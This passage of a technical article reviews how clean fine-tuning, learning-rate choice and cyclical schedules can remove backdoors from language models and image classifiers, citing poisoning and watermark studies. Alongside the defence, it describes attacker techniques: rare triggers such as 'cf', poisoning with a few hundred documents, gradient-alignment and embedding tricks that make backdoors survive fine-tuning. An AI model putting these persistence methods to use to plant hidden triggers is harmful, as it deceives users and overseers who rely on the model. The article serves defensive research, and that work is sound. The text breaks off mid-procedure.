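# Learning rate, training length and forgetting when fine-tuning backdoors out of language models

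## How a backdoor in a language model can fade during clean training

A backdoor in a language model is behaviour that an attacker has trained into the model and that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a certain word or phrase. The model behaves normally on all other inputs, so ordinary testing is likely to miss the backdoor. The simplest remedy is clean fine-tuning, which means training the model further on data that contain no triggers and no backdoor behaviour. This sometimes makes the backdoor fade. Whether it does depends a lot on how much the extra training changes the model's weights and how large each step is.

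In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained a backdoor into Pythia, an openly published model with 6.9 billion weights (the adjustable numbers that determine what a model writes). They resumed its original training from the halfway point and mixed in poisoned texts that switch from English to German after a trigger. The resulting model continued English prompts in English unless the trigger appeared, in which case it switched to German. In other experiments, the trigger made a model produce gibberish, or made a safety-trained chat model comply with harmful requests that it otherwise refused. For the gibberish backdoor, 250 poisoned documents were enough in models of up to 13 billion weights. Those documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text, so an attacker does not need to control much of the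 data.

Backdoors in classifiers, models that sort texts into categories, are simpler still. In *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) poisoned BERT, a small language model from 2018, so that the meaningless string "cf" made it classify negative film reviews as positive. Adding "cf" to one review that complained of a lifeless movie raised the model's confidence that the review was positive from 0.10% to 100%.

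### The defender's position and the tools

A defender typically has the model's weights, either because they downloaded the model or because they trained it on text that nobody fully checked. They also have some clean data or can make some. They do not know the trigger and may not know whether one exists, so they cannot simply train the model on triggered inputs with correct answers.

A defender who doesn't know the trigger also can't measure whether the backdoor is fading. *How to reduce capability degradation from off-model SFT*, a 2026 post, describes experiments in which one team plants backdoors and another tries to remove them without training on a trigger. However, the post's results rely on checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) that were chosen using the backdoor rate. The post acknowledges that a real defender couldn't choose them this way, so results of this kind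 somewhat overstate how well the method works. A defender also can't rely on the safety training that a developer would run anyway, since the backdoors in Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024) persisted through it.

Clean fine-tuning is usually supervised. The defender collects prompts with the desired answers, and training makes those answers more probable. The loss is high when the model assigns those answers a low probability. At each step, the training program takes a small batch of examples, computes the gradient of the loss (the direction of weight change that raises the loss fastest) and moves the weights the opposite way. The learning rate, η, sets how far they move. An epoch is one pass through the whole dataset, and the schedule sets how the learning rate changes during training. Kurita and colleagues fine-tuned for three epochs in batches of 32, with a learning rate of 0.00002 (2e-5)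 and a linearly declining schedule. On a dataset of 32,000 examples, this would take 3,000 steps.

In full-weight fine-tuning, every weight of the model may change. To save resources, low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to add to them. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (Luong and Chen, 2026) writes a layer's new weight matrix as W + sΔW, where W is the original matrix, s is a scaling factor, and ΔW = BA is the product of a tall, thin matrix B and a short, wide matrix A. For a square layer 4,096 numbers across and a correction of rank 64 (the width of B), LoRA trains about half a million numbers, compared with 16.8 million for full-weight fine-tuning. However, LoRA tends to be worse at making a model forget backdoors.

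### Scoring a removal

The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model shows the backdoor behaviour. For the language switch, Souly and colleagues count the triggered outputs that change language. Kurita and colleagues insert the trigger into examples from outside the attacker's target class, such as negative reviews, and count how many the model assigns to the target class. A backdoor can be fully removed without this rate reaching zero, because classifiers also make ordinary mistakes. Their unpoisoned comparison model put 4.2% of the triggered negative reviews in the positive class, so removal is complete once the rate falls to that level.

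Attack success rate alone is a poor measure of backdoor removal, since anyone can drive it to zero by wrecking the model, so an evaluation also needs to measure how much capability survives. *How to reduce capability degradation from off-model SFT* does this with MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, dividing the model's score after the removal by its score before. The trade-off curve shows the best capability that the defender can keep at each remaining attack success rate.

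A trivial method sets the baseline for the curve. Suppose the defender keeps the original backdoored model, with 100% of its capability and 100% attack success, and a copy with all weights set to zero, which has 0% of both. For each question, the defender chooses a model at random, using the original with probability 70%. On average this gives 70% capability and 70% attack success. Other probabilities give other points on the same diagonal, and a removal method achieves something only if it keeps more capability than this baseline at the same attack success.

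Choosing at random between two models gives, on average, a weighted mean of their capability and attack success, so the published curves never fall below the straight line between any two of their points. If one checkpoint keeps 90% capability at 10% attack success, using it half the time and the original model the other half gives 95% capability at 55% attack success. A third checkpoint with 85% capability at 40% attack success isn't worth using, because a mixture of the other two reaches about 93% capability at the same attack success. The area under the curve summarizes it as one number, which is 0.5 for the diagonal and close to 1 for a method that removes the backdoor with almost no loss of capability.

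### What one clean step does to the backdoor

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier learned behaviour as a side effect of training on something else. It is usually a nuisance, but a defender wants the model to forget the backdoor while keeping the other behaviour it has learned.

It is not obvious that it should happen at all, given that the clean data never contain the trigger. Li, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning*, describe both sides of the matter. A rare trigger such as "cf" hardly ever occurs in ordinary text, so fine-tuning may leave the model's response to it unchanged. But the trigger has its effect through the same layers that process everything else, and clean training does change those. Once enough of these inner connections have shifted, the trigger may no longer produce the attacker's output. (Their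 own attack plants the backdoor in the model's first layers, which fine-tuning shifts least.)

The fading can be slow. When Souly and colleagues trained their poisoned Pythia models for at least 1,700 more steps on only clean text, attack success fell gradually from nearly 100%, at a rate that varied with how they had mixed in the poison. In one version, attack success fell faster at first than in another but was higher after 3,000 steps. Both versions had started with near-perfect attack success, so their starting rates did not predict how long either backdoor would last.

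For a single step the effect can be worked out on paper. Let L_b be the backdoor loss, which is low when the model reliably gives the attacker's output on triggered inputs. The defender wants it to rise. Let g_b be its gradient and g_c the gradient of the loss on clean data. A clean step moves the weights by −ηg_c, and the backdoor loss then changes by approximately

ΔL_b ≈ −η(g_b·g_c) + ½η²(g_c′H_b g_c)

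Here H_b is the matrix of second derivatives of the backdoor loss, and g_c′H_b g_c measures how sharply that loss curves upward in the direction of the clean step.

Kurita and colleagues use the first term of this expansion to explain why fine-tuning can overwrite a backdoor. If the two gradients point in opposite directions, their product g_b·g_c is negative and the clean step raises the backdoor loss, whereas clean training strengthens the backdoor if they point the same way. An attacker can exploit this by adding a penalty during poisoning whenever the two gradients oppose each other, as Kurita and colleagues did.

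But the first term is often close to zero. In a space with billions of dimensions, the gradients of two unrelated tasks tend to be nearly orthogonal, so their dot product is near zero. g_b is also very small if the attacker trained until the backdoor loss stopped falling. That leaves the curvature term, which grows with the square of the learning rate.

Small numbers show how the two terms compete. Suppose that the curvature term g_c′H_b g_c is 200 and that g_b·g_c is 0.5, a slight alignment in the attacker's favour. (The learning rates here are chosen for easy arithmetic, and practical ones are far smaller.)

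| Learning rate η | First term | Curvature term | Change in backdoor loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | −0.0005 | +0.0001 | −0.0004 |
| 0.005 | −0.0025 | +0.0025 | 0 |
| 0.01 | −0.005 | +0.01 | +0.005 |
| 0.03 | −0.015 | +0.09 | +0.075 |

At the lowest learning rate, the clean step slightly strengthens the backdoor. At 0.005, the two terms cancel. Tripling the rate from 0.01 to 0.03 increases the curvature term ninefold and the net damage to the backdoor fifteenfold. If the gradients were exactly orthogonal, only the curvature column would apply and every step would do some damage, but a step at 0.001 would do 900 times less than a step at 0.03.

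*BadCLIP++* (Liang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack based on this competition between the terms. It targets CLIP, a model that matches images with captions and does not write text. The attack's training aligns the backdoor gradient with the clean one and reduces the curvature of the backdoor loss around the poisoned weights. As long as the gradients agree at least slightly, a small enough clean step cannot raise the backdoor loss. In the paper's tests, ordinary fine-tuning left attack success at 99.99%, whereas it cut the success of BadNets, an older and cruder attack, from 97.00% to 64.52%. The guarantee covers only small steps that stay near the poisoned weights. Larger steps fall outside it, which is somewhat encouraging for defenders, but that does not mean they remove the backdoor.

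### From one step to a whole run

The formula is a local approximation that holds only while the gradient and the curvature stay roughly constant. Removing a backdoor may take hundreds or thousands of steps, over which both change. Many trainers also use Adam, an optimiser that rescales the gradient separately for each weight, so the actual step is not quite −ηg_c. The formula helps explain why raising the learning rate can increase the damage more than proportionally, but it can't predict the step at which a particular backdoor will vanish.

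When comparing whole runs, people usually start with a rough estimate of how far the weights moved, which is the learning rate times the number of steps. If the schedule changes the rate, the estimate is the sum of the rates over all steps. In the earlier example, the rate starts at 2e-5 and declines linearly to zero over 3,000 steps, so the sum is 0.03, half of what a constant rate would give.

By this measure, 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.01 and 1,000 steps at 0.001 are the same. That is reasonable if successive steps point in the same direction. If they point in unrelated directions, they partly cancel, and the distance from the starting point grows only with the square root of the number of steps. With gradients of length 1, the short run then ends about 0.1 from its start and the long one about 0.03. The curvature term depends on the square of the distance, so the short run would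 raise the backdoor loss about ten times as much. Real training probably lies between these cases. A defender can also directly measure the weight-space distance, usually the Euclidean distance between the starting and final weights, without knowing the trigger.

The same expansion applies to everything else the model has learned. Replacing L_b with the loss on arithmetic problems, or on refusing harmful requests, shows how a clean step affects that ability. If the clean data exercise the ability, the first term lowers its loss and can offset the damage from curvature. An ability that the clean data leave out is as easily forgotten as the backdoor. The defender therefore has to move the weights far enough to remove the backdoor but not so far that the model loses abilities they want to keep, and they can measure only the damage to those abilities.

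## Choosing the learning rate

Most of the direct evidence that a high learning rate removes backdoors comes from small classifiers, and the oldest comes from attackers testing their own work. Kurita and colleagues wanted a backdoor that would survive whatever fine-tuning a victim might choose, so they tested theirs on film reviews, changing the victim's settings one at a time. Their most durable attack combines the gradient penalty with a step before poisoning, in which they replace the trigger's embedding (the list of numbers that represents a word inside the model) with the average embedding of ten words typical of positive reviews. Raising the learning rate from the usual 2e-5 to 5e-5 reduced attack success from 100% to 65%. No other single change lowered it nearly as much. It was 99.7% with batches of 8 instead of 32, and 100% with plain gradient descent instead of Adam.

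The higher rate also reduced accuracy somewhat. With a rate of 5e-5 and batches of 8, a model without any backdoor classified 90.9% of clean reviews correctly, compared with 92.9% at the default settings. Since this model had no backdoor, the drop came from the settings alone. The same settings lowered attack success to 63.1% for the most durable attack and to 39.5% for BadNets. In offensive-language detection, however, the most durable attack still succeeded 100% of the time. These settings could not be used for spam detection, because the loss diverged (grew instead of settling) at any rate above 2e-5.

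Kurita and colleagues also considered another explanation, that a backdoor weakens whenever the victim's learning rate differs from the attacker's. They repeated the poisoning with a learning rate of 5e-5 and a batch size of 8, and the backdoor was no more durable. They advise defenders to fine-tune at a learning rate close to the one at which the loss diverges.

Li and colleagues measured the effect of the learning rate in more detail, again for BERT and film reviews, with rates from 2e-5 to 1e-4. All the backdoors worked at 2e-5 and started to fade at 5e-5. By 7e-5, both BadNets, the crudest attack, and the gradient-penalty attack succeeded less than 50% of the time. The backdoor in the model's first layers weakened but lasted until the rate was too high for training to converge properly. At 1e-4, the top of the usable range, it still flipped 56.5% of the triggered reviews, compared with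 18.0% for the gradient-penalty attack, 12.0% for BadNets and 8.9% for a model without a backdoor.

These thresholds don't carry over to other tasks. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned spam filters at a learning rate of 5e-5, the BadNets attack still succeeded 82.1% of the time on one email dataset and 33.6% on another.

In contrast, *Watermarking Pre-trained Language Models with Backdooring* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2022) found that backdoors in BERT survived fine-tuning at every learning rate tested up to 1e-4. The backdoors were watermarks, which let a model's owner prove later that a copy is theirs. They work the same way as malicious backdoors, so anyone removing them is in the defender's position. Gu, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned on film reviews at 5e-6, 1e-5, 2e-5, 1e-4 and 1e-3, combining each rate with five batch sizes from 8 to 128. At 1e-3, training failed to converge.

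One likely reason is that Gu and colleagues changed only the embeddings of the trigger words, which fine-tuning tends to alter less than the higher layers. But they tried nothing between 1e-4 and 1e-3, where there might have been a high but usable rate. The method was also not durable on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, where ordinary fine-tuning at 2e-5 left a related watermark with a success rate of only 6.95%, compared with nearly 100% without that fine-tuning. A defender therefore can't rely on one learning rate to remove backdoors in general, because the rate needed depends on where the backdoor sits and on the clean data.

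### A rule for a defender who cannot see the backdoor

The most useful rule for choosing a learning rate comes from work on image classifiers. In *REFIT*, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2021) suspected that earlier researchers had used too low a rate when they concluded that fine-tuning could not remove watermarks from these models. One widely cited experiment had used 0.001, a hundredth of the starting rate of the original training.

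In one experiment, a watermarked network was fine-tuned on a fifth of the original training images, starting at a learning rate of 1e-5 that doubled every 20 epochs. Almost nothing had changed by the time the rate reached about 0.001. The effect became noticeable around 0.005, but the watermark's success rate fell far enough only at still higher rates. After each doubling, accuracy on ordinary images dropped and then recovered over the next 20 epochs. The watermark's success rate kept falling throughout, because the clean images retrained the network on the ordinary task but not on the watermark.

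In a single run of this kind, the result at each rate also reflects all the earlier training. This effect is limited because each rate is twice the previous one, so learning rate times steps adds up to about the same total over all the earlier stages as over the current one.

Chen and colleagues turned the pattern into a rule for choosing the starting rate without knowing the trigger. The rate should be high enough that accuracy on clean data drops considerably within the first few steps, which suggests that the weights have moved far enough to disturb the watermark. It should also be low enough that accuracy recovers by the end of training. If the rate is too high for that, the defender is more or less training a new model from scratch and gets little benefit from the old one.

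In the main experiments, the learning rate started at 0.05 and declined, and training stopped when training accuracy no longer improved, typically within 20 epochs. With 80% of the original training data, this removed the watermarks and gave networks more accurate than the watermarked ones. The earlier low-rate methods left watermark accuracy above 95%. With 20% of the data, fine-tuning at the higher rate still removed the watermarks, but accuracy typically fell by about 2 points on a task with ten kinds of object and by up to 5 on one with a hundred. Penalizing changes to the weights that matter most for clean images recovered nearly 1 point on the first task and up to 3 on the second.

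If the rate is too low, the backdoor may also only appear to be gone. In *Persistence of Backdoor-based Watermarks for Neural Networks*, Ngo, Heng and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned watermarked image classifiers at 1e-4, 5e-4 and 1e-3, then trained them again on the original clean images for 30 epochs. After fine-tuning at 1e-4, the extra training brought back many of the watermarks, some of them to 100%, although the images contained no triggers. The watermarks came back less reliably after fine-tuning at the higher rates. The researchers' explanation is that a low rate leaves the weights in the same basin of the loss surface, where the minimum suits both the clean task and the watermark, so more clean training can return them to that minimum. A defender seldom has the original training data, but someone else may later train the cleaned model on similar data, which could have the same effect.

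### Large models and small amounts of clean data

The rule from *REFIT* depends on the clean data being able to repair whatever a high learning rate breaks. This is roughly true for an image classifier when a fifth of its training set is available. A large language model has far more abilities than any small clean dataset covers, so accuracy on that dataset can recover while abilities outside it stay damaged.

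There are signs of forgetting even at a cautious learning rate. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) planted eight backdoors in each of several models of 1 to 8 billion weights by training them on web text for 50 steps at 3e-5. During this training, the 8-billion-weight Qwen3 model fell from 74.7 to 70.0 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, but rose from 79.6 to 82.4 on easy science questions. A defender who tracked only the science questions would have missed the drop. The paper attributes it to the continued training on web text, since the backdoors made little difference.

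*When the World Lies* (2026) provides the clearest test of high learning rates with little data, but it examines backdoors in world models rather than language models. A world model predicts the consequences of actions so that a separate program, the actor, can learn to act from the predictions. The experiment fine-tuned a backdoored world model and a clean control with the same settings, trained a new actor with each, and measured the reward each actor earned with and without the trigger.

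| Clean data | Learning rate | Backdoored model, reward without → with trigger | Clean control, reward without → with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 1e-4 | 952.1 → 16.9 | 957.1 → 955.2 |
| Full | 1e-3 | 811.1 → 65.3 | 863.0 → 845.6 |
| Full | 3e-3 | 647.8 → 669.5 | 155.7 → 121.0 |
| Low | 1e-4 | 963.6 → 48.8 | 957.2 → 953.8 |
| Low | 1e-3 | 959.2 → 120.1 | 890.4 → 864.9 |
| Low | 3e-3 | 52.0 → 59.4 | 50.8 → 43.1 |

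At a learning rate of 3e-3 the trigger no longer makes a difference, but with little data the actor fails with or without it. With the full data, the backdoored model keeps about two thirds of its reward, while the control loses more than four fifths under identical treatment. Luck may therefore explain much of the backdoored model's better result, especially since each cell comes from a single new actor. At 1e-3 both the models and the backdoor still work. It is unknown whether any rate between 1e-3 and 3e-3 would remove the backdoor without ruining the model, and quite possibly none would.

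Few studies have compared learning rates for fine-tuning generative language models on clean data. Bouger and colleagues come closest with a sweep on an 8-billion-weight Llama model, but their training data were not entirely clean. They inserted the trigger of one known backdoor into 1% of the texts, followed by the ordinary continuation, which taught the model to ignore that trigger. The higher the learning rate, the more this training also suppressed the other backdoors. This result is encouraging for high rates, although including the known trigger may have caused much of the suppression.

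The control run, which used no triggers, left the backdoors intact at a learning rate of 3e-5. This is weak evidence about the effect of the rate, because the run lasted only 20 steps. The learning rates of those steps add up to about 0.0006, roughly a fiftieth of the 0.03 in the earlier BERT example.

Other recent experiments on generative models report results without varying the removal rate:

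- In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026), ordinary fine-tuning of AI agents left attack success at 8%, 20% and 7% in models of 3, 7 and 30 billion weights. More training on the same data lowered it further in the 7-billion-weight model but did not eliminate it.
- *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) describes a backdoor designed to survive later training, which kept 100% attack success after clean-up training when its target task was school mathematics.
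- Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, searched for the rate that installed backdoors best, and then kept it for removal as well.

The last choice is convenient, but there is no reason to expect the best rate for planting a backdoor to also be the best for removing it. The worked example below covers a direct comparison of 1e-4 and 3e-4 on a 70-billion-weight Llama model.

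The rule probably carries over to language models in part. An early drop in performance is still a reasonable sign that the weights have moved. Recovery on the clean data is much weaker evidence than it was for image classifiers, so the defender also needs to check for recovery on tasks the clean data do not cover.

### When the training data are themselves poisoned

The advice above applies when the backdoor is in the model and the data are clean. It reverses when the model is clean and the data are suspect. Zhu, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Moderate-fitting as a Natural Backdoor Defender for Pre-trained Language Models*, found that a model trained on partly poisoned data learns the main task first and the backdoor later. Few examples contain the trigger, whereas nearly all teach the task. Stopping early or training slowly can therefore teach the model most of the task and little of the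 backdoor.

RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, was fine-tuned for ten epochs on film reviews, some of which contained a fixed trigger sentence. At a learning rate of 2e-5, attack success was 100% and clean accuracy was 94.8%. At 1e-6 these were 94.1% and 93.0%, and at 5e-7 they were 60.8% and 91.6%. Cutting the number of epochs worked better here, as one epoch at 5e-6 gave 35.2% attack success and 90.8% clean accuracy.

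The last two runs, ten epochs at 5e-7 and one at 5e-6, have the same learning rate times number of epochs. Zhu and colleagues describe trading learning rate for epochs as approximately equivalent. The two runs did have similar accuracy, but their attack success rates differed by 25 points.

Lowering the learning rate or training for fewer epochs did little on a collection of news articles when the attacker rewrote whole sentences into an unusual grammatical form instead of inserting a word. This is probably because a change to the whole text is easier to learn than one odd word, so the model no longer learns the backdoor more slowly than the task.

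When a defender suspects both the model and the data, a learning rate high enough to disturb the old backdoor is also high enough for the model to learn a new one from the data. The lower rates that protected RoBERTa would probably leave an existing backdoor almost untouched. It makes more sense to clean or replace the data first than to look for a rate that disturbs the old backdoor without letting in a new one.

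### Batch size, warm-up and optimiser

Batch size seems to matter less than the learning rate. In the experiment by Kurita and colleagues, reducing the batch size from 32 to 8 quadrupled the number of steps per epoch, and so the sum of the learning rates over all steps, but attack success fell by only 0.3 points. Raising the rate from 2e-5 to 5e-5 increased the sum only 2.5 times, yet attack success fell by 35 points. This could be because larger steps do disproportionate damage, because successive steps partly cancel out, or both. Combining the two changes left attack success at 63.1%, barely lower than with the higher rate alone.

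Warm-up means raising the rate gradually from near zero at the start of training, which helps keep the first steps from destabilising the model. Bouger and colleagues warmed up over the first 10% of their steps. None of these experiments compares backdoor removal with and without warm-up, so the reason to use it is stability. Warm-up also affects how a defender applies the rule from *REFIT*, because the early drop in accuracy will come only once the rate is near its peak.

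The effect of a learning rate depends on the optimiser. Adam rescales gradients, so the rate roughly sets how far a typical weight moves in one step, whereas in plain gradient descent that distance also depends on the size of the gradient. Chen and colleagues' rate of 0.05 worked for plain gradient descent on an image network, but with Adam it would destroy a language model. The attacker's optimiser can matter too. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, which describes a replication of *Sleeper Agents* on two Llama models, reports that whether training removed the backdoor depended partly on the optimiser used to insert it. The defender usually can't find out which optimiser the attacker used.

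### Running a sweep

No published procedure covers the whole task for large language models, so the one below combines the findings above with some judgement. It applies to full-weight fine-tuning with Adam, and LoRA needs a separate learning-rate sweep.

1. Prepare three models. The first is the suspect model. The second is a copy of it with test backdoors that the defender has planted and can therefore measure. They should be of several kinds, ideally including one in the early layers, since the crude ones disappear first. The third is a trusted model of similar size, if one exists, to show what each rate costs when there is no backdoor to remove.

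2. Start at 1e-5 and go up in factors of about three, to 3e-5, 1e-4, 3e-4 and 1e-3, stopping at the first rate that clearly ruins the model. Every run should start from the original weights, with the same data order, batch size, number of steps and schedule. Raising the rate within a single run, as in *REFIT*, is cheaper and gives a quick idea of where the limit lies, but it cannot show what one rate does by itself.

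3. Search more finely just below the limit. In the curve from Li and colleagues, the two weaker backdoors went from fully working at 2e-5 to below 50% at 7e-5, and training started to fail above 1e-4. Threefold spacing could easily miss such a narrow window. If 1e-4 is acceptable and 3e-4 is not, the next rates to try are about 1.4e-4, 2e-4 and 2.8e-4.

4. Log the training loss and the size of the gradient at every step. At regular intervals, and more often during the first tenth of the run, measure the loss on clean examples held back from training, the scores on tasks that the clean data do not cover, the refusal rate on harmful requests (which high rates can also damage), the weight-space distance, and the attack success rate of each test backdoor. Save a checkpoint each time.

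5. Reject a rate as too high if the loss diverges, if the held-back loss has not returned close to its starting value by the end, or if the other tasks lose more than a limit fixed before the sweep. Reject it also if attack success falls only because the model has stopped producing sensible answers, which is why the test backdoors need scoring with and without their triggers. A rate is probably too low if performance never dips and the test backdoors survive. Before giving up on it, though, it is worth checking whether the run was simply too short.

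6. Repeat the best two or three rates with different random seeds, and drop any whose result depends on the seed. If several still remove the test backdoors within the limit, take the highest. The attacker's backdoor may be tougher than the defender's own, and the extra margin costs only capability that the defender has already agreed to lose. If none does, the choice of rate alone will not solve the problem for this model and this amount of data.

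## Raising and lowering the learning rate in cycles

If no fixed learning rate removes the backdoor without lowering accuracy too much, the defender can vary the rate within a run. *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks* (Sha, He and colleagues, 2022) proposes a schedule called super-fine-tuning, which alternates between high rates, meant to make the model forget the backdoor, and low rates, meant to restore its ordinary accuracy.

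The learning rate rises linearly from a base of 3e-4 to a peak of 0.1, falls back to the base, and repeats. After about ten epochs the peak drops to 0.001, and these smaller cycles continue to the end of the run to limit overfitting. The stated 500 iterations are probably the length of one cycle. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training photos of ten kinds of object, an epoch takes 196 steps with batches of 256, so the high-peak phase would contain about four cycles.

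The schedule came from a comparison of fixed learning rates. At 0.0001, attack success stayed high even after 100 epochs. At 0.001, the backdoors faded gradually over 100 epochs. At 0.1, they disappeared within one epoch, but accuracy on clean images fell. One epoch at 0.1 and 100 epochs at 0.001 have the same sum of learning rates, about 20, so that rough measure works fairly well here.

The hardest case was fine-tuning a finished classifier on a clean version of its own training data. Sha and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with the Blended attack, whose trigger is a faint second picture laid over the image. Ordinary fine-tuning left attack success at 97.8% after 100 epochs. Super-fine-tuning lowered it from 99.8% to 8.1%, about the rate at which a clean model would choose the attacker's class. Accuracy stayed near 94%.

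The method was less reliable with less data. With 20% of the training images it reduced attack success to 4.4%, but with 10% the Blended attack on CIFAR-10 still succeeded 95.4% of the time. Raising the peak learning rate from 0.1 to 0.3 fixed this in almost all cases. On CIFAR-100, the higher peak cut the Blended attack's success rate from 98.8% to 0.4%. It also reduced accuracy, which fell from 91.9% to 88.1% on CIFAR-10.

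Part of the failure at 10% may come from too few steps rather than too little data. Ten epochs on 5,000 images take only about 200 steps. If a cycle still lasted 500 steps, the high-peak phase ended before the rate reached its peak. A defender with little data should therefore set the cycle length in steps and check that whole cycles fit into the run.

### One cycle or several

These results don't show that the cycles themselves matter. Ordinary fine-tuning used the same learning rate as the original training, which the paper gives as 0.001 in one place and apparently as 0.0001 in another. At either rate, the learning rate summed over one 500-step cycle (about 25) is larger than the sum over 100 epochs of ordinary fine-tuning (at most 20). A fairer comparison would use a single rise and fall with the same peak, which the paper does not report.

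A moderate learning rate might also have done well. *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes* (2024) describes an image-model defence whose fine-tuning stage worked best at a rate of 0.01. At 0.001, accuracy was highest but the defence failed against Blended and one other strong attack, and at 0.1 accuracy fell sharply.

*On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models* (Li, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) tested a single rise and fall in the learning rate per update. The study updated backdoored image classifiers 15 times on new, gradually changing images. A fixed rate of 0.5 removed the backdoors but reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92% to 60%. When the rate instead rose from zero to 0.5 and fell back to zero within each update, the first update removed the backdoor in most cases, and accuracy after all 15 updates was still 91%. The paper used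 a loose standard for removal, counting a backdoor as gone once its attack success rate fell below 50%. Even so, the result suggests that ending at a low rate protects accuracy and that repeating the cycle may be unnecessary.

The same paper offers a theoretical reason to start high and end low. Suppose that a share α of the training data is poisoned, and that the clean loss and the backdoor loss both curve upward everywhere, by at least σ_b and σ_p respectively. The clean loss then has a single minimum, and the poisoned model lies no further from it than

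α‖∇L_p‖ / (ασ_p + (1 − α)σ_b)

where ∇L_p is the gradient of the backdoor loss at the clean minimum. Clean training closes this gap fastest if the rate at step t is 1/(σ_b t), which is high at first and then shrinks. Removal is certain in this setting because clean training has nowhere else to converge. Real networks have many minima, however, and some of them keep the backdoor.

The theory also implies that heavier poisoning takes longer to undo, but the experiments only partly support this. As the share of poisoned data grew, the backdoors at first survived more updates, but beyond a certain share they survived fewer and eventually none. *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning* (Min, Qin and colleagues, 2023) likewise found that ordinary fine-tuning of image classifiers worked when at least 10% of the training data had been poisoned and mostly failed at 5% or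 less. With 1% poisoning, the BadNets attack still succeeded 99.83% of the time after fine-tuning.

Sha and colleagues poisoned 10% of the data in every attack on a classifier, which may have made their backdoors unusually easy to remove. Raising and lowering the learning rate once did work across a range of poisoned shares, which is somewhat reassuring. But Souly and colleagues needed a far smaller share to poison a language model than any of these image experiments used.

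### What changes for a language model

Even in the runs that failed, Sha and colleagues had 10% of the original training set, whereas the defender of a large language model usually has none of the model's original training data. Lacking that data does not necessarily prevent the removal of a backdoor. In another experiment, they took networks backdoored on CIFAR-100, gave them a new output layer and fine-tuned them on CIFAR-10. Super-fine-tuning cut the success rate of the BadNets attack from 94.5% to 9.6% within three epochs, and accuracy on the new task was 93.6%. But these networks only had to perform the new task, and the experiment did not measure how much of the old one they had forgotten.

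People keep a language model for its existing abilities. Each peak in the learning rate may damage abilities that the clean data do not exercise, and the low-rate phases cannot repair them, so several cycles could do more harm than one. If the dataset is small, the model may also start to memorise the examples, because it trains on the same ones in every cycle.

BERT also has a much narrower range of usable learning rates. The image schedule's peak rate is more than 300 times its base rate, whereas the highest usable rate in the earlier BERT experiments was only about five times the usual one. *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models* (2021) found that high rates could hurt BERT's performance on clean data. As with the starting rate in *REFIT*, a defender should not copy the values 3e-4, 0.1 and 0.001 for a language model trained with Adam.

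No published study appears to have tested a cyclical schedule for removing a backdoor from a language model. Recent removal experiments use simpler schedules. Bouger and colleagues kept the rate constant after warm-up, while Huang and colleagues warmed up for 10 steps and then lowered the rate along a cosine curve without raising it again.

### Evidence from continued pretraining

The closest evidence for language models comes from work on updating them with new text. Pretraining, the initial training on a large body of text, usually ends at a low learning rate. To continue pretraining efficiently, developers often raise the rate and lower it again, which is called re-warming. This resembles one cycle of super-fine-tuning, although none of the experiments involved a backdoor.

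Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues (2024), in *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*, trained a model of 405 million weights on the Pile, a large collection of English text, and then re-warmed it from 3e-5. When training continued on a newer English collection, the loss on the Pile rose by as much as 0.35 with a peak rate of 3e-4 and by 0.45 with a peak of 6e-4. Some of this was due to the new text. But when they re-warmed the model on the Pile itself, the loss still rose by 0.1 and 0.2, so a higher rate alone causes some forgetting. (A rise of 0.1 means the model assigns each correct next word-piece about 10% less probability on average.)

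The loss recovered slowly, even when training on billions of tokens of the original data. A defender with a few thousand examples can't assume that a short phase at a low learning rate will do better.

Gupta, Thérien and colleagues (2023), in *Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models*, ran similar experiments on a small Pythia model. They suggest that the model may climb out of a minimum as the learning rate rises and return towards the same one as the rate falls. If so, a backdoor that fades near the peak rate could come back as the rate falls. This idea also fits Ngo and colleagues' explanation of why watermarks in image classifiers returned after fine-tuning at a low rate. Neither group tested this idea on a backdoored language model.

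Training with repeated learning-rate cycles can still produce a good language model. Ibrahim and colleagues trained a model on three successive portions of the same text collection, raising and then lowering the learning rate on each portion. The model performed about as well as models whose rate stayed constant between portions. However, each portion contained 100 billion tokens, and all three covered the same kinds of text.

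Mixing in some of the original data, known as replay, prevented most of the forgetting. Training on 300 billion tokens of newer English text raised the loss on the Pile from 2.17 to 2.44, but only to 2.23 with 5% replay. Training on German raised it to 3.56, which 25% replay limited to 2.33. In a 10-billion-parameter model, 5% replay also reduced the final loss on the Pile, from 1.98 to 1.79.

Replay may matter most at high learning rates. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) trained very small models on English and then on Spanish. High rates during the Spanish training normally made the models forget more English, but with replay they learned Spanish quickly at a high rate and kept most of their English.

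A defender without the original data can approximate replay with varied public text and tasks. Training on these protects the abilities they exercise, and should do little to preserve a backdoor as long as they don't contain its trigger. Data close to the original might also return the model to its old minimum and restore the backdoor, so replay also needs to be tested on models with planted backdoors.

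### Trying cycles on a language model

Given the image results, cycling is worth trying if the sweep of fixed rates has failed or left only a narrow choice of rates. The procedure below is a cautious extrapolation from those results. It is again for full-weight fine-tuning with Adam, and it uses the same planted test backdoors and held-back tasks as the sweep.

1. Take the highest acceptable rate from the sweep as the first peak and a tenth of it as the base. If the sweep allowed 1e-4, the rate moves between 1e-5 and 1e-4. In a cycle of T steps, the rate at step t is

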